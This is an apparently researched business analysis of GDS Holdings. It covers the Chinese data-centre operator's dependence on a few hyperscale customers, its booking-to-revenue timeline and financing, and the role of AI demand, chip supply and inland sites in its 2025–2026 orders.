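# GDS Holdings, its hyperscale customers and AI demand for data centres in China

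## What GDS does and how much it depends on a few large customers

GDS Holdings is a Shanghai-based company that builds data centres in China and rents out space, power and cooling in them. Its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. Its founder, William Huang, is still its chairman and chief executive. In *GDS does data centers*, an article for the business news site Bamboo Works, Yu (2026) calls GDS China's largest third-party operator, meaning the largest that houses other companies' computers. Its revenue in 2025 was 11.43 billion yuan (about US$1.63 billion), according to its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026).

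### What GDS sells

GDS earned 88.8% of its 2024 revenue from colocation, according to its annual report for that year (Form 20-F). Colocation customers buy, own and operate their servers, including any AI chips, and pay GDS rent and power charges. GDS provides the data hall, electricity, cooling and backup generators. Nearly all the remaining revenue came from consulting and from managed services, in which GDS staff also look after part of a customer's IT or its links to public clouds. Equipment sales brought in 0.2 million yuan.

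Hyperscale customers matter most to GDS. These are cloud and internet companies that rent capacity in very large blocks, often whole halls or buildings. They use it for ordinary cloud hosting and, increasingly, for AI computing, which is either training (creating a model) or inference (running the finished model for users). GDS may not be able to tell which of these a customer is doing. It warned investors in the same annual report that it may know little about what customers do with AI in its buildings and may have little control over it.

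GDS long reported its sales in square metres of floor but now mostly uses megawatts (MW), which measure the electrical power a site can supply; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Customers signed for more than 96,000 square metres in 2025, which GDS equated with over 300 MW on its March 2026 earnings call. This gives a rough conversion of a little over 3 kilowatts per square metre of newly sold floor.

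GDS's contracts run for years because it has to pay for land, grid connections and construction before it can bill anyone. At the end of 2024 it owed 43.1 billion yuan, more than four times that year's revenue. GDS also holds many of its buildings on leases of 15 to 20 years. Customers typically take 12 to 24 months to fill the space they have agreed to take, so a one-year contract would make no sense for them either. GDS's sales agreements include take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it.

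Some of GDS's customers have the engineers to build their own data centres and do so, but renting gives them faster access to approved sites and leaves GDS to raise the construction money. A new data centre in mainland China needs a project filing and an energy review, and local governments around the largest cities apply the rules strictly. Huang told analysts in August 2026 that applications go through the municipal, provincial and then national planning authorities, and that officials now favour market leaders. Even a customer with enough money can't get a new site approved quickly, so it has reason to rent from a company that already holds approved sites. In March 2026 GDS had land with 700 MW of power in its established markets, the sites in and around the largest cities, where data reaches users with little delay.

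GDS's neutrality also attracts customers. Its data centres connect to all the major telecoms networks, and many of them host the largest Chinese and global public clouds, according to an April 2026 GDS notice to investors. A bank can therefore keep its own servers in the same building as the cloud it wants to use, which also suits the cloud provider.

### Two customers, nearly half the business

Each year GDS has to disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue. It had two such customers in each year from 2021 to 2024.

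| Share of GDS's revenue | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer | 23.7% | 25.3% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| Second-largest customer | 22.2% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| Both together | 45.9% | 45.3% | 45.4% | 43.4% |

The 2021 column uses an older accounting basis. GDS (2025) removed DayOne, its former international arm, from its continuing operations and restated earlier years to match. GDS still holds a minority stake in DayOne. The restatement probably explains why the shares GDS first reported for 2022 (25.1% and 19.9%) and 2023 (27.9% and 16.8%) were slightly lower, but the differences are too small to matter. The shares run to 2024, although GDS filed its annual report for 2025 on 29 April 2026.

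The two largest customers' combined share of revenue barely changed between 2022 and 2024, but the amount from each changed considerably. Multiplying the shares by total revenue suggests that revenue from the largest customer rose 28%, from about 2.3 billion yuan to 3.0 billion, while revenue from the second-largest fell by a fifth, from about 1.85 billion to 1.49 billion. The comparison assumes that the same two companies held the two places throughout, which GDS doesn't state. GDS's total revenue grew by just over a billion yuan over those two years, and the increase from the largest customer was equal to about three-fifths of that.

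Committed capacity is all the floor area that customers have contracted for, including area they have not yet moved into. It is a little more concentrated than revenue. At the end of 2024 the largest customer held 33.7% of it, or roughly 212,000 of about 630,000 square metres, and the second largest held 14.3%. A year earlier, before GDS separated out DayOne, the shares were 34.0% and 13.7%. No other customer reached 10%.

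The largest customer's share of floor space is almost five percentage points higher than its share of revenue, while the second customer's two shares are nearly equal. The largest customer may have moved into a smaller part of the space it has signed for than other customers have, or it may pay less per square metre. Either is plausible for a very big buyer, and the published totals don't show which explains the gap.

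GDS's business is even more concentrated by sector. At the end of 2024, cloud companies held 55.1% of committed area and internet companies 31.8%, for a total of about 87%. Banks, telecoms carriers, multinationals and other customers held the remaining 13% or so. A year earlier, on the older basis, cloud companies held 56.2% and internet companies 32.5%.

These figures count end users. When GDS contracts with an intermediary, it treats the company using the space as the customer. This is more useful for measuring dependence, because a large tenant that contracts through several intermediaries still counts as one customer. However, if an AI start-up rents computing from a cloud company whose servers are in a GDS data centre, the start-up's demand is probably counted under the cloud company.

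Two customers already supplied 46% of GDS's revenue in 2021, before the AI boom. Yet Lee, in *GDS turns profitable after years of losses, but it's not all rainbows*, a Bamboo Works article of March 2026, described the company's earlier enterprise client base as "typically quite fragmented" and credited the boom with bringing in a new group of larger hyperscale buyers. "Fragmented" may well describe the banks and multinationals in the remaining eighth of the floor space, but not the company as a whole. Lee also warned that concentration was rising. The top two customers' combined share had, if anything, slipped up to 2024, but the warning seems to fit the 2026 orders better.

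### Which companies are they?

GDS reports each of its two largest customers' share of its business but doesn't name them. The little public information about particular companies comes from other sources.

According to GDS's account of its history, Alibaba placed its first order with the company in 2014 and recognised it as a preferred vendor and strategic partner for data-centre services in 2017. GDS is the supplier, but it made these statements in a document for investors, where inventing such a large customer would be reckless.

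GDS says Tencent also placed its first order in 2014 and made GDS a preferred vendor in 2017. GDS described the two customers as the two largest internet companies in China.

GDS's managers named no customers on the August 2026 earnings call, nor did Lee or Yu name any in writing about the company's 2026 announcements. These sources therefore don't show whether Baidu is a customer.

The same goes for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Identifying it as one of the large unnamed tenants would be a guess based on its size.

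A partnership in 2017 shows that Alibaba and Tencent were both important to GDS then, but it isn't enough to identify them as the customers behind the 29.0% and the 14.4%. The order of the largest customers, or even which companies were among them, could have changed by 2024.

### Who ordered in 2026

In March 2026 Huang reported 200 MW of new orders since the start of the year, plus more than 500 MW in non-binding memoranda of understanding. The combined 700 MW came "mainly from three of our largest customers". GDS had sold a little over 300 MW in the whole of 2025, which was three times the level of the previous few years. The 700 MW was equal to almost two-fifths of GDS's total bookings (all capacity under binding commitment), which the company put at 1.8 GW at the end of that March.

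"Three of our largest" need not mean the top three, but in August GDS said it had won "significant new business from each of the three largest hyper-scale customers" in the first half of the year, when bookings came to 470 MW. It did not say how the orders divided among them. At the end of 2024, the third-largest customer held less than a tenth of the floor space. If that customer has been ordering on the scale of the other two, GDS is moving from two dominant tenants to three, which would be a slightly healthier form of concentration. If most of the megawatts went to the largest customer, GDS is becoming more dependent on it.

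In August that year, Huang said GDS had also started to build relationships with "a group of emerging AI leaders", which he did not name, and that they might bring additional demand later. When Sara Wang, an analyst at UBS, asked whether their needs or contract terms differed from those of established cloud companies, he answered that the relationships were only just starting, that a couple of large hyperscale customers still drove most new business, and that finding new customers was the right way to diversify. The transcript is garbled where he seems to say how much business the AI companies had already placed, so it is unclear whether they had ordered anything significant, and as of mid-2026 they are best treated as prospects.

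### What the dependence costs, and what it brings

GDS warns in its annual report that a customer that supplies a large part of its revenue gains "a degree of pricing leverage", and that hyperscale customers use their size to ask for lower rates and more time to pay and move in. Companies write such warnings with their lawyers and tend to list every risk they can think of, so the passage alone does not show that any of this has happened.

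The average time GDS waited for payment rose from 81 days in 2022 to 98 in 2024, because more of its contracts let customers pay quarterly in arrears instead of monthly. This is roughly what one would expect if large customers were winning better terms, though GDS does not attribute the change to them. In March 2026 Daniel Newman, the chief financial officer, reported that the wait had fallen from 109 days in the last quarter of 2024 to 82 a year later, after GDS tightened its collections. Prices have been falling too, for reasons that include a glut of new capacity and customers' bargaining power.

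A customer may also leave or build its own data centres. In 2023 one of GDS's major customers moved out of several of its Beijing data centres. GDS believes that companies in China are on the whole outsourcing more of their data centres, but it concedes that the trend may not last. Even a credible threat to build gives a customer bargaining power. Many contracts allow early termination for a penalty that is usually smaller than the revenue GDS would lose. If the largest customer had cut its spending by a tenth in 2024, GDS would have lost about 300 million yuan, more than half of that year's growth in revenue.

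Some GDS data centres have a single tenant, so if that tenant is slow to install its servers, no other customer in the building can make up the shortfall. Once the agreed move-in period ends, the customer may pay the minimum billable amount, or GDS may renegotiate case by case. GDS is in a weak position to insist on payment from a customer with a third of its floor space. It also acknowledges that serving one company may in practice prevent it from signing that company's direct competitors.

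GDS counters that its long relationships with customers are valuable. Huang claims that "all the key customers" trust the company, and argued in August 2026 that they would come to rely on it more because it had secured sites and power ahead of its rivals. The record partly supports him. Customers who first ordered in 2014 were strategic partners three years later, the largest customer's spending rose by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024, and the three largest hyperscale customers all placed further orders in the first half of 2026. The second-largest customer's payments fell between 2022 and 2024, however, which is harder to reconcile with his argument. Repeat orders also don't reduce customers' bargaining power, and a returning customer that keeps growing has more of it at each contract negotiation.

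## How an order becomes a data centre and then revenue

A large order can take two years to produce full revenue for GDS. GDS does most of the building in the first year, and the customer's payments rise gradually over the second. GDS took record orders in the first half of 2026 but, because of this delay, expected only modest growth in profit for the year.

### Signing, building and moving in

GDS described the usual timetable on its August 2026 earnings call. The customer signs a sales agreement for a set amount of power at a particular site, on take-or-pay terms, and GDS reports the commitment as a booking. The agreement also fixes a delivery date, up to four quarters later, by which GDS must have the space ready. The customer then moves in, installing its servers and beginning to pay for the capacity it has booked. Newman, the finance chief, said the move-in period varies between contracts.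 For its forecasts, GDS assumes that customers fill the space evenly over four quarters.

GDS sometimes delivers well before the four-quarter limit. It won a 152 MW order in the first quarter of 2025 and was delivering it by its third-quarter call that year, according to a transcript from the investor site Stock Alarm (2025).

Take-or-pay terms protect GDS less in the early stages than the name suggests. Yang Liu of Morgan Stanley asked in August whether they would protect GDS's revenue if customers' chips arrived late. Newman replied that the delivery date was fixed but that customers could move in faster or slower than forecast, though he didn't expect a large difference. He did not say that a customer without servers would pay in full from the delivery date. Minimum payments generally start only after the agreed move-in period, so a customer short of chips can leave much of a finished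 hall empty for months while paying little for it.

The four-quarter assumption is also at the short end of the usual 12 to 24 months. GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) still warns that new data centres usually need several years to reach high utilisation. Newman said GDS had been trying to select contracts with shorter move-in periods and fixed commitments, so newer orders may well fill faster than older ones did.

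### Reservations

Many sales agreements also contain a reservation, in which GDS holds further capacity for the customer, typically at the same site. A customer planning a large computing cluster wants to know that it can expand there later. When Edison Lee of Jefferies asked whether this was a kind of memorandum of understanding, Newman said "not exactly", because the booking and the reservation are in the same document.

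A reservation is much weaker than a booking because the customer makes no take-or-pay commitment, even though GDS has to keep the capacity available. By August 2026, GDS had added 600 MW of reservations that year, and it expected to add more than 1 GW over the full year.

Huang said customers had exercised all their reservations over the previous 12 to 18 months. Demand was rising throughout that period, so this record is weak evidence of what customers would do if they had to cut their plans. It also can't include much of the 600 MW, which GDS had only just agreed to hold. If a customer dropped a reservation, GDS would have kept a site from other buyers for nothing. This matters most in its established markets, where customers have already reserved nearly all the power GDS has left to sell.

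### A 100 MW order

New capacity costs GDS an average of about 20 million yuan per MW to build, so a 100 MW order costs it about 2 billion yuan. GDS expects the capacity in its backlog (booked but not yet billed) to earn an average of 2.2 million yuan per MW a year in adjusted EBITDA, its measure of operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and certain other items. At that rate, the 100 MW would earn 220 million yuan a year once full, or 11% of its construction cost.

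GDS plans to borrow about 60% of the cost of each project. Here that means 1.2 billion yuan of debt, about 5.5 times yearly EBITDA, and 800 million yuan of GDS's own money. At a 10% yield, the bottom of the range GDS gives, the debt would be six times EBITDA.

The table assumes that GDS builds everything in the first year and pays its suppliers promptly, and that the customer then moves in evenly over four quarters.

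| Year after signing | Construction spending | Capacity billed at year end | Adjusted EBITDA for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 billion yuan | None | None |
| Second | None | 100 MW | About 110 million yuan |
| Third and later | None | 100 MW | 220 million yuan |

On these figures, GDS gets its 2 billion yuan back between ten and eleven years after the customer signs, before interest and tax. Interest starts when GDS draws the loans, well before the customer pays anything. If the customer took eight quarters to move in instead of four, GDS would lose another 110 million yuan of EBITDA, half a year's worth, while its debt stayed the same.

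In August GDS raised its 2026 sales target to 1 GW. Building that much would cost about 20 billion yuan, including 8 billion of GDS's own money. Newman said the company had nearly 20 billion yuan of cash, although it also had 9.2 billion of debt due within a year. GDS can raise more for new data centres by selling finished ones to its C-REIT, a property investment trust listed in China. In August regulators were reviewing the first such sale since the trust's flotation.

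### Lower prices

New capacity will earn GDS much less per megawatt than its existing capacity does. Adjusted EBITDA in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.41 billion yuan, an annual rate of about 5.6 billion. Customers had booked a little over 2 GW by then, but GDS was not yet billing for 757 MW of it. The remaining 1.3 GW or so was therefore earning more than 4 million yuan per MW a year, while GDS expects 2.2 million from the unbilled backlog. The comparison is rough, partly because the total includes profit from other services, but rounding alone does not explain a gap this large.

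GDS tracks its prices through monthly revenue per square metre. Newman forecast that this figure would be 3% lower in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that it might fall by a similar amount in 2027. It is falling because GDS is selling more space in new markets far from the largest cities, where prices are lower, and is still bringing older contracts down to current market prices, which Newman expected to take about another 18 months. Huang seemed to add that market prices themselves had stabilised.

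Revenue per square metre also understates how far prices per megawatt have fallen, because new halls supply more power per square metre. In the second quarter, customers booked 260 MW across about 65,000 square metres, or 4 kilowatts per square metre, compared with an average of about 2.4 in the space already in use.

Newman responded by pointing analysts to the earnings and yield on new business. Lower prices need not reduce the yield if building costs fall by as much, and GDS still expects a yield of 10% to 11%. Older capacity earning a little over 4 million yuan per MW would have yielded 11% only if it had cost nearly 40 million yuan per MW to build, about twice the present figure. On the August call, GDS gave no earlier building cost to check this against. The yield on new projects is also a forecast for when those projects are full, and much of the backlog is still under construction.

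### The backlog in 2026

GDS began 2026 with a backlog of 450 MW. Customers booked 470 MW in the first half and moved into a net 145 MW, which should have left 775 MW, but GDS reported 757 MW. Customers probably gave up the missing 18 MW, since net new commitments in the second quarter were about 5,400 square metres smaller than the gross figure.

By floor area, a little over a third of the mid-year backlog was in halls GDS had already finished. Customers had committed to 92.4% of the space in service but were using 79.2%, so about 90,000 square metres was committed but unused. About 152,000 square metres more of committed space was still under construction.

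GDS expected customers to move into another 90 MW during the second half, for a total of 235 MW in 2026. Most of that capacity was ordered in 2025 or earlier, so the 2026 orders add little to 2026 profit. Excluding one-off items and earnings from data centres it had since sold, GDS's adjusted EBITDA rose 12.7% in the first half. Its guidance implied growth of 6.5% for the whole year, which leaves almost no growth for the second half.

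Newman forecast more than twice as much move-in for 2027 as for 2026, most of it in the second half of 2027. Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs spoke of nearly 700 MW, a figure Newman neither confirmed nor corrected.

GDS's own timetable provides a check on these numbers, assuming that GDS delivers each 2026 order at the four-quarter limit, that customers fill the space over the next four quarters, and that GDS reaches its 1 GW sales target with sales spread evenly across the second half. About 350 MW of the 2026 orders would then start billing in 2027, about 300 MW of it after June. With the 215 MW that would remain from older orders, the total for 2027 would be about 570 MW, which fits Newman's forecast comfortably. To reach 700 MW, GDS would have to deliver a good part of the new capacity early, as it did with the 152 MW order.

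### Building faster than it pays

When GDS reported its third-quarter results on 25 November 2026, it cut its guidance for the year's capital spending from 10 billion yuan to about 8.5 billion. That figure counts only what GDS pays during the year. *GDS Q3 2026*, an article by Sean (2026) for the markets site Second Order, reports Newman as saying that the work done in 2026 would come to about 12 billion yuan and that GDS would pay the rest later. So GDS hadn't cut back on building. It had 191,930 square metres under construction, up from 170,355 at the end of June, and customers had already committed to 91.3% of it.

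The difference of about 3.5 billion yuan is in effect a loan from GDS's suppliers. GDS's accounts payable were 1.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025. If all the unpaid construction bills are recorded there, the balance will nearly triple in a year. Companies don't normally count such bills as debt when they report their ratio of debt to EBITDA, so GDS will look a little less indebted by that measure than it is.

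Sean blames the slow move-in, because GDS has to carry the cost of each hall for about a year while the customer fills it. That is probably part of the explanation. But GDS had plenty of cash in the middle of the year, and with a record amount of building under way, it had good reason to ask for longer payment terms even if its customers were on schedule. There was also no sign of customers falling behind in the third quarter, when GDS's utilisation rose to 81.2%, from 79.2% in June. Newman expects it to drop back into the 70s, presumably because new halls will open faster than customers can fill them. The gap between capacity in service and capacity in use is wider at VNET, a rival Chinese operator. At the end of September, its customers were using 797 MW of the 1,127 MW it had in service for large tenants.

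In the third quarter, revenue rose 10%, but gross profit fell 2% and GDS made a loss of 5.5 million yuan for its shareholders, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Power costs seem a likelier cause of the fall in gross profit than empty halls, since GDS blamed mainly power costs for a similar fall in the second quarter. Empty halls could become a bigger problem in 2027, because GDS starts charging depreciation on a data centre as soon as it opens, whether or not the customer has moved in.

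The brokerage Daiwa forecasts that GDS will deliver a backlog of about 1.15 GW over 2027 and 2028, but that the rise in revenue may slip to the second half of 2028, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site. Daiwa cut its EBITDA forecasts for those two years by 10% to 16% and its target for the Hong Kong share price from HK$50 to HK$20. It still recommended buying the shares, and it welcomed GDS's decision to publish a delivery schedule for the backlog. GDS's share price had already fallen by nearly 60% in 2026, so the lower target may partly reflect that fall.

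If customers filled their space as GDS assumes, about 1.2 GW would start billing over 2027 and 2028, which is close to Daiwa's total. On GDS's assumptions, about four-fifths of the 2026 orders would be billing by the middle of 2028, but Daiwa thinks the main rise may come after that. A six-month delay across 1.15 GW would cost GDS nearly 1.3 billion yuan of EBITDA, or about a fifth of the EBITDA it expects for all of 2026.

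## How new orders moved from cloud hosting to AI, 2023 to 2026

GDS's customers signed for roughly 100 MW of new capacity a year from 2022 to 2024, more than 300 MW in 2025 and 470 MW in the first half of 2026. GDS says AI is the main reason for the increase. The floor area reported in its filed results confirms that orders surged, but the only evidence for AI's share of them is what its managers have said.

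| Period | New bookings | What GDS said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 100 MW | Reducing debt was a priority |
| 2024 | About 100 MW | It might know little about customers' use of AI |
| 2025 | Over 300 MW | AI made up about 65% of bookings (November) |
| First half of 2026 | 470 MW | AI was the main driver of future opportunities (August) |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates based on GDS's remark that it sold about three times as much in 2025 as in each of the previous three years.

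### Weak demand and a cautious seller

China's cloud companies were growing slowly when AI chatbots took off. Alibaba, a long-standing GDS customer, reported that its cloud revenue rose only 3% in the last quarter of 2023 and 6% in the second quarter of 2024. This was partly because Alibaba was dropping low-margin projects, but a cloud business growing at that rate needs few new data halls.

GDS also became selective about new orders after setting a target in early 2023 for reducing its debt, because each order required more borrowing. Its low bookings in those years therefore understate what customers would have ordered from a company with more money to spend.

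Even so, the floor area figures in GDS's *Announcement of the First Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) suggest that demand was weak. Between March and December 2024, the space customers had committed to grew by about 21,000 square metres, while the space they were using grew by more than 49,000. Customers were moving into space from earlier orders more than twice as fast as they were adding new orders, net of cancellations. Over the same nine months, the share of space under construction that already had a customer fell from 72.6% to 64.1%. That left more than a third of it without a customer, which would be unlikely if debt had been GDS's only constraint.

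GDS's debt minus its cash has since fallen from about 6.6 times annualised quarterly adjusted EBITDA at the end of March 2025 to about 5.5 times by June 2026. Some of the growth in bookings between those dates probably reflects GDS's greater freedom to accept orders, as well as stronger customer demand.

### The 152 MW order

In the first quarter of 2025 a single hyperscale customer ordered 152 MW from GDS, more than GDS had been selling in a whole year. The order covered two sites, Langfang near Beijing and Changshu near Shanghai. Huang said it "evidences increasing demand in Tier 1 markets driven by AI developments", but he did not say in that statement what the customer would run there.

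The space is built for dense computing. Customers signed for 41,256 square metres in the quarter, and that total includes other orders besides the 152 MW one, so the large order's density is at least about 3.7 kilowatts per square metre. The average in space already in use by mid-2026 was about 2.4. *订单跑在收入前，透过万国数据看数据中心的真相* (光锥智能, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, reports that AI has pushed the power of a single server cabinet above 20 kilowatts. Modern cloud servers are also denser than older ones, so the order's density is consistent with AI use but doesn't prove it.

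GDS still described its approach to new bookings as "highly selective" when it announced the order in May 2025. It expected to spend only 4.3 billion yuan on construction and equipment that year. Some existing customers were also still giving up space. They gave up 11,378 square metres during the quarter, equal to more than 25% of the new space signed for.

Bookings then slowed. GDS had sold 240 MW by the end of September 2025, so at most 88 MW came in the second and third quarters combined. That was still faster than in 2024, but without the one big order, 2025 would have looked like a modest recovery.

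### From 500 MW to 1 GW

GDS's original sales target for 2026 was 500 MW, already well above its record. It booked about 210 MW in the first quarter and 260 MW in the second, and in August it doubled the target to 1 GW. To reach that, it needed another 530 MW in the second half. 光锥智能 reported that GDS's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 13.3% the day after the announcement.

The area figures support the claim of a surge. GDS reported that customers' total commitments grew by almost 121,000 square metres in the year to June 2026, net of the space they gave up. It had customers for 89.2% of the space it was building, up from 74.7% a year earlier. Its construction programme was growing quickly, but with much less speculative building than in 2024.

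The growth in space under construction that already had a customer gives a rough minimum for new orders in the third quarter. That space was about 152,000 square metres at the end of June, and Sean's figures imply about 175,000 at the end of September. The increase of 23,000 square metres would come to a little over 90 MW at the second quarter's density. Actual bookings were probably higher, because any hall with a customer that opened during the quarter was no longer counted as under construction.

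Daiwa seems to expect GDS to meet the 1 GW target or come close to it. The 1.15 GW backlog in 中金在线's summary appears to be Daiwa's forecast for the end of 2026. With an opening backlog of 450 MW and 235 MW of move-ins, GDS would need to book about 950 MW over the year to reach that figure.

### How much of it is AI?

GDS's managers have given three figures that measure slightly different things. On the third-quarter call in November 2025, they said AI made up about 65% of that year's bookings (GDS, 2025). In March 2026, they expected AI to provide 60–70% of new business for the year. In August 2026, they described a roughly even split between GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers.

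These figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI's share fell from 65% to 50%. The November figure describes orders already signed, while the March figure is a forecast, made when the sales target was half what it later became. The August figure is about hardware. An AI service needs CPUs as well as GPUs, to prepare data, run databases and handle users' requests, so a customer could order a hall for an AI product and fill much of it with CPUs. If all three figures describe broadly similar orders, between a tenth and a fifth of the new capacity is for AI work that runs on CPUs.

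GDS does not publish a definition of an AI order. It could be counting halls designed for GPUs, orders that customers describe as AI, or all the growth from a cloud company whose sales are rising because of AI. Each method would give a different percentage. GDS also depends on customers to tell it what they plan to install.

The 152 MW order made up 63% of the 240 MW that GDS booked in the first nine months of 2025. If GDS counted the whole order as AI, it accounts for nearly all of the 65% AI share, and almost everything else GDS sold in that period was for traditional cloud or other uses. If GDS counted only part of it, AI demand was spread more widely. GDS has not said which it did, so the 65% share is weak evidence that its customers were generally moving to AI.

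The 2026 forecast is better evidence of broad demand, since the three largest hyperscale customers all placed significant orders in the first half. But investors have no public figures to check the AI share against, whereas they can compare a booking in megawatts with the committed floor area in the next results, and later with construction and revenue.

Taken at face value, GDS's percentages also imply a large increase in orders that were not for AI. These would have been about 105 MW of the 300 MW sold in 2025, as much as GDS had sold in total in each of the previous three years. If GDS sells 1 GW in 2026 and AI makes up 60–70% of that, the remaining 300–400 MW would be three or four times that earlier annual total. Managers say traditional cloud has grown too, partly because of AI. A company that adopts an AI service often moves more of its data and software to the same cloud, which then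 needs more ordinary servers.

That makes AI orders hard to separate from cloud orders. It also means that GDS depends on AI for a larger share of its new business than the headline figure. If AI spending fell, GDS would probably also lose some of the orders it classes as traditional cloud.

### Customers' spending

GDS gives two reasons for the surge. The first is that its customers are spending more on AI. One of them, Alibaba, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. That November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the sum might be too small. By then Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing at 34% a year.

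Tencent's capital spending more than tripled in 2024, to about 77 billion yuan. It planned to spend more in 2025, but in November it said the total would be lower than forecast because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Baidu said in late 2025 that it had invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI since launching its Ernie chatbot in March 2023. ByteDance is private and publishes much less. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, about half of it on AI processors.

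These sums don't translate directly into orders for GDS, because most of the money goes on servers, chips and the companies' own buildings, some of it abroad. Rent paid to GDS generally isn't capital spending. But new servers need data centre space, and a company that buys them faster than it can build halls has to rent. The plans of Alibaba and Tencent are the most relevant, because GDS has named both as customers, while Baidu's and ByteDance's show only that the market is growing.

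### Chips

The second reason is chip supply, which held orders back in 2025 and, according to GDS, has since improved. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, and sales stopped. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits. The US government agreed to allow sales again that summer, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued rules for those sales in January 2026.

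The timing fits GDS's explanation reasonably well. Its bookings slowed just after the April restriction and rose sharply early in 2026. But orders this large are irregular, so two quiet quarters after a 152 MW order would not have been surprising even with plenty of chips. Tencent's spending cut is stronger evidence, because Tencent is a buyer and gave the shortage as its reason.

Chinese chips have made GDS's customers less dependent on US export policy. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release new versions of its Ascend AI chips every year through 2028. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. A customer that signs with GDS in 2026 will not need most of its chips until 2027 or 2028, so it can order a data hall based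 on the chips it expects to have by then.

Customers that switch to Chinese chips may also have to rent more megawatts to do the same work. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, used more than twice as much power as Nvidia's leading system for the same computing. Some of the growth in GDS's bookings could come from this difference in efficiency, in which case megawatts would overstate the growth in the AI computing its customers plan to do.

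## Where the AI capacity goes and whether it is for training

GDS says its bookings in the first half of 2026 were split about evenly between its established and new markets. Its managers associate the new markets mainly with training, but the company publishes no breakdown between training and inference, and the indirect evidence is weak.

### Why training can be far from users

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips exchange data constantly, so they need to be close to one another. No user is waiting for a reply, though, and the customer can copy its data to the site beforehand and send the finished model elsewhere afterwards. The customer can therefore choose a site for its cheap, plentiful power.

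Users wait for inference and most cloud services, so distance can matter. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. Zhongwei is roughly 1,650 km from Shanghai, which adds at least 16 milliseconds to every round trip. If an online shop in Shanghai had to query a database in Zhongwei 100 times, one after another, to build a page, the shopper would wait more than a second and a half longer. A chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer would hardly seem slower, because the question and the answer each travel the distance only once. Much inference could therefore run far from users too, unless it depends on data that the customer keeps near the big cities.

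光锥智能 assigns inference to the established markets and large-scale training to the new ones. In March 2026, Huang described a less strict division. He said the new markets were used mainly for training, with some inference, and that developers of large language models were also ordering space near the big cities to run their models for users.

Huang expected 65–70% of new business to go to the new markets, but it was split evenly between new and established markets in the first half. Timing may explain some of the difference, since GDS had more than 400 MW of orders and memoranda of understanding for new markets in March but had booked only about 235 MW there by the end of June. The new markets' share could rise again, because they contain nearly all the land GDS has left to sell.

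### Four new sites

| Site | Location | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia, about 300 km from Beijing | Bookings, and an investment agreement with the city |
| Horinger | Inner Mongolia, about 400 km from Beijing | Bookings |
| Zhongwei | Ningxia, about 1,000 km from Beijing | Talks with customers |
| Shaoguan | Guangdong, about 200 km from Guangzhou | Bookings |

GDS calls Horinger, Zhongwei and Shaoguan official national hubs. The label refers to a 2022 government plan, usually called East Data, West Computing, that steers new data centres towards chosen areas, many of them inland. Ulanqab was not among the three sites Huang named in March, though Inner Mongolia as a whole is one of the plan's hub regions. Shaoguan is in the south, close enough to Guangzhou and Shenzhen for most inference.

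The largest published plan is for Ulanqab. In June 2026 GDS agreed with the city government to invest more than 30 billion yuan there over five years, 光锥智能 reported. At GDS's current building cost, that would pay for about 1.5 GW. The planned cluster would connect directly to renewable generators and get at least 80% of its power from renewables. Large cloud companies now include renewable energy in their purchasing standards. However, according to the same article, it costs more than coal power, which would reduce the saving from moving inland.

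The sum is large even for GDS, which in May planned to invest 30–50 billion yuan across all its sites over three years. The agreement with Ulanqab is not a customer order, and GDS says it times construction to match bookings, so actual spending will depend on how many customers sign up.

### Land before power

GDS's reported land bank grew quickly, but much of the new land didn't yet have power. In November 2025 GDS (2025) said it had secured about 900 MW of "powered land" in and around the largest cities. On a call in March 2026, Sara Wang of UBS said the total had reached 3.7 GW, a fourfold increase in one quarter. Huang was more cautious on the same call, saying that GDS held 700 MW of powered land in established markets and was "working on" a further 3 GW in new ones.

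By May, GDS had a "secured" land bank of nearly 4 GW. Huang said the company typically buys land from the government and receives a power quota, or permission to use a certain amount of electricity, as customers commit. Most of the increase was therefore in land for which GDS expected to get power. In August, after further bookings and reservations, it still had about 3 GW available.

Once the municipal government has given its commitment, GDS applies for the power, first to the provincial office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and then to the NDRC itself. Huang did not say how long this takes.

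Huang said in March that governments in the new markets look at a company's record, finances and customer backing before they let it buy land. Other operators entered these markets before GDS, but he argued that the stricter criteria would help it catch up. They probably will, since a newcomer without a large tenant would struggle to get a site. The criteria also make GDS more dependent on its largest customers, because it needs their orders to obtain power as well as to earn revenue.

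Huang also said western China had only about 30 GW of power available for future growth, which he considered limited. On the same call, Newman estimated the national market for new data centres at around 3 GW a year. At that rate, 30 GW would last about ten years even if every new data centre went west. On that estimate, the region doesn't seem about to run out of power, though approvals could still be scarce and demand could grow well beyond 3 GW a year.

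### Racks, cooling and power density

Server racks typically drew 4–6 kilowatts (kW) before AI pushed their power above 20 kW, according to 光锥智能. A server with eight powerful GPUs can draw around 10 kW, as much as a dozen or more ordinary servers. Customers also pack GPUs closely together because short cables let the GPUs exchange data faster.

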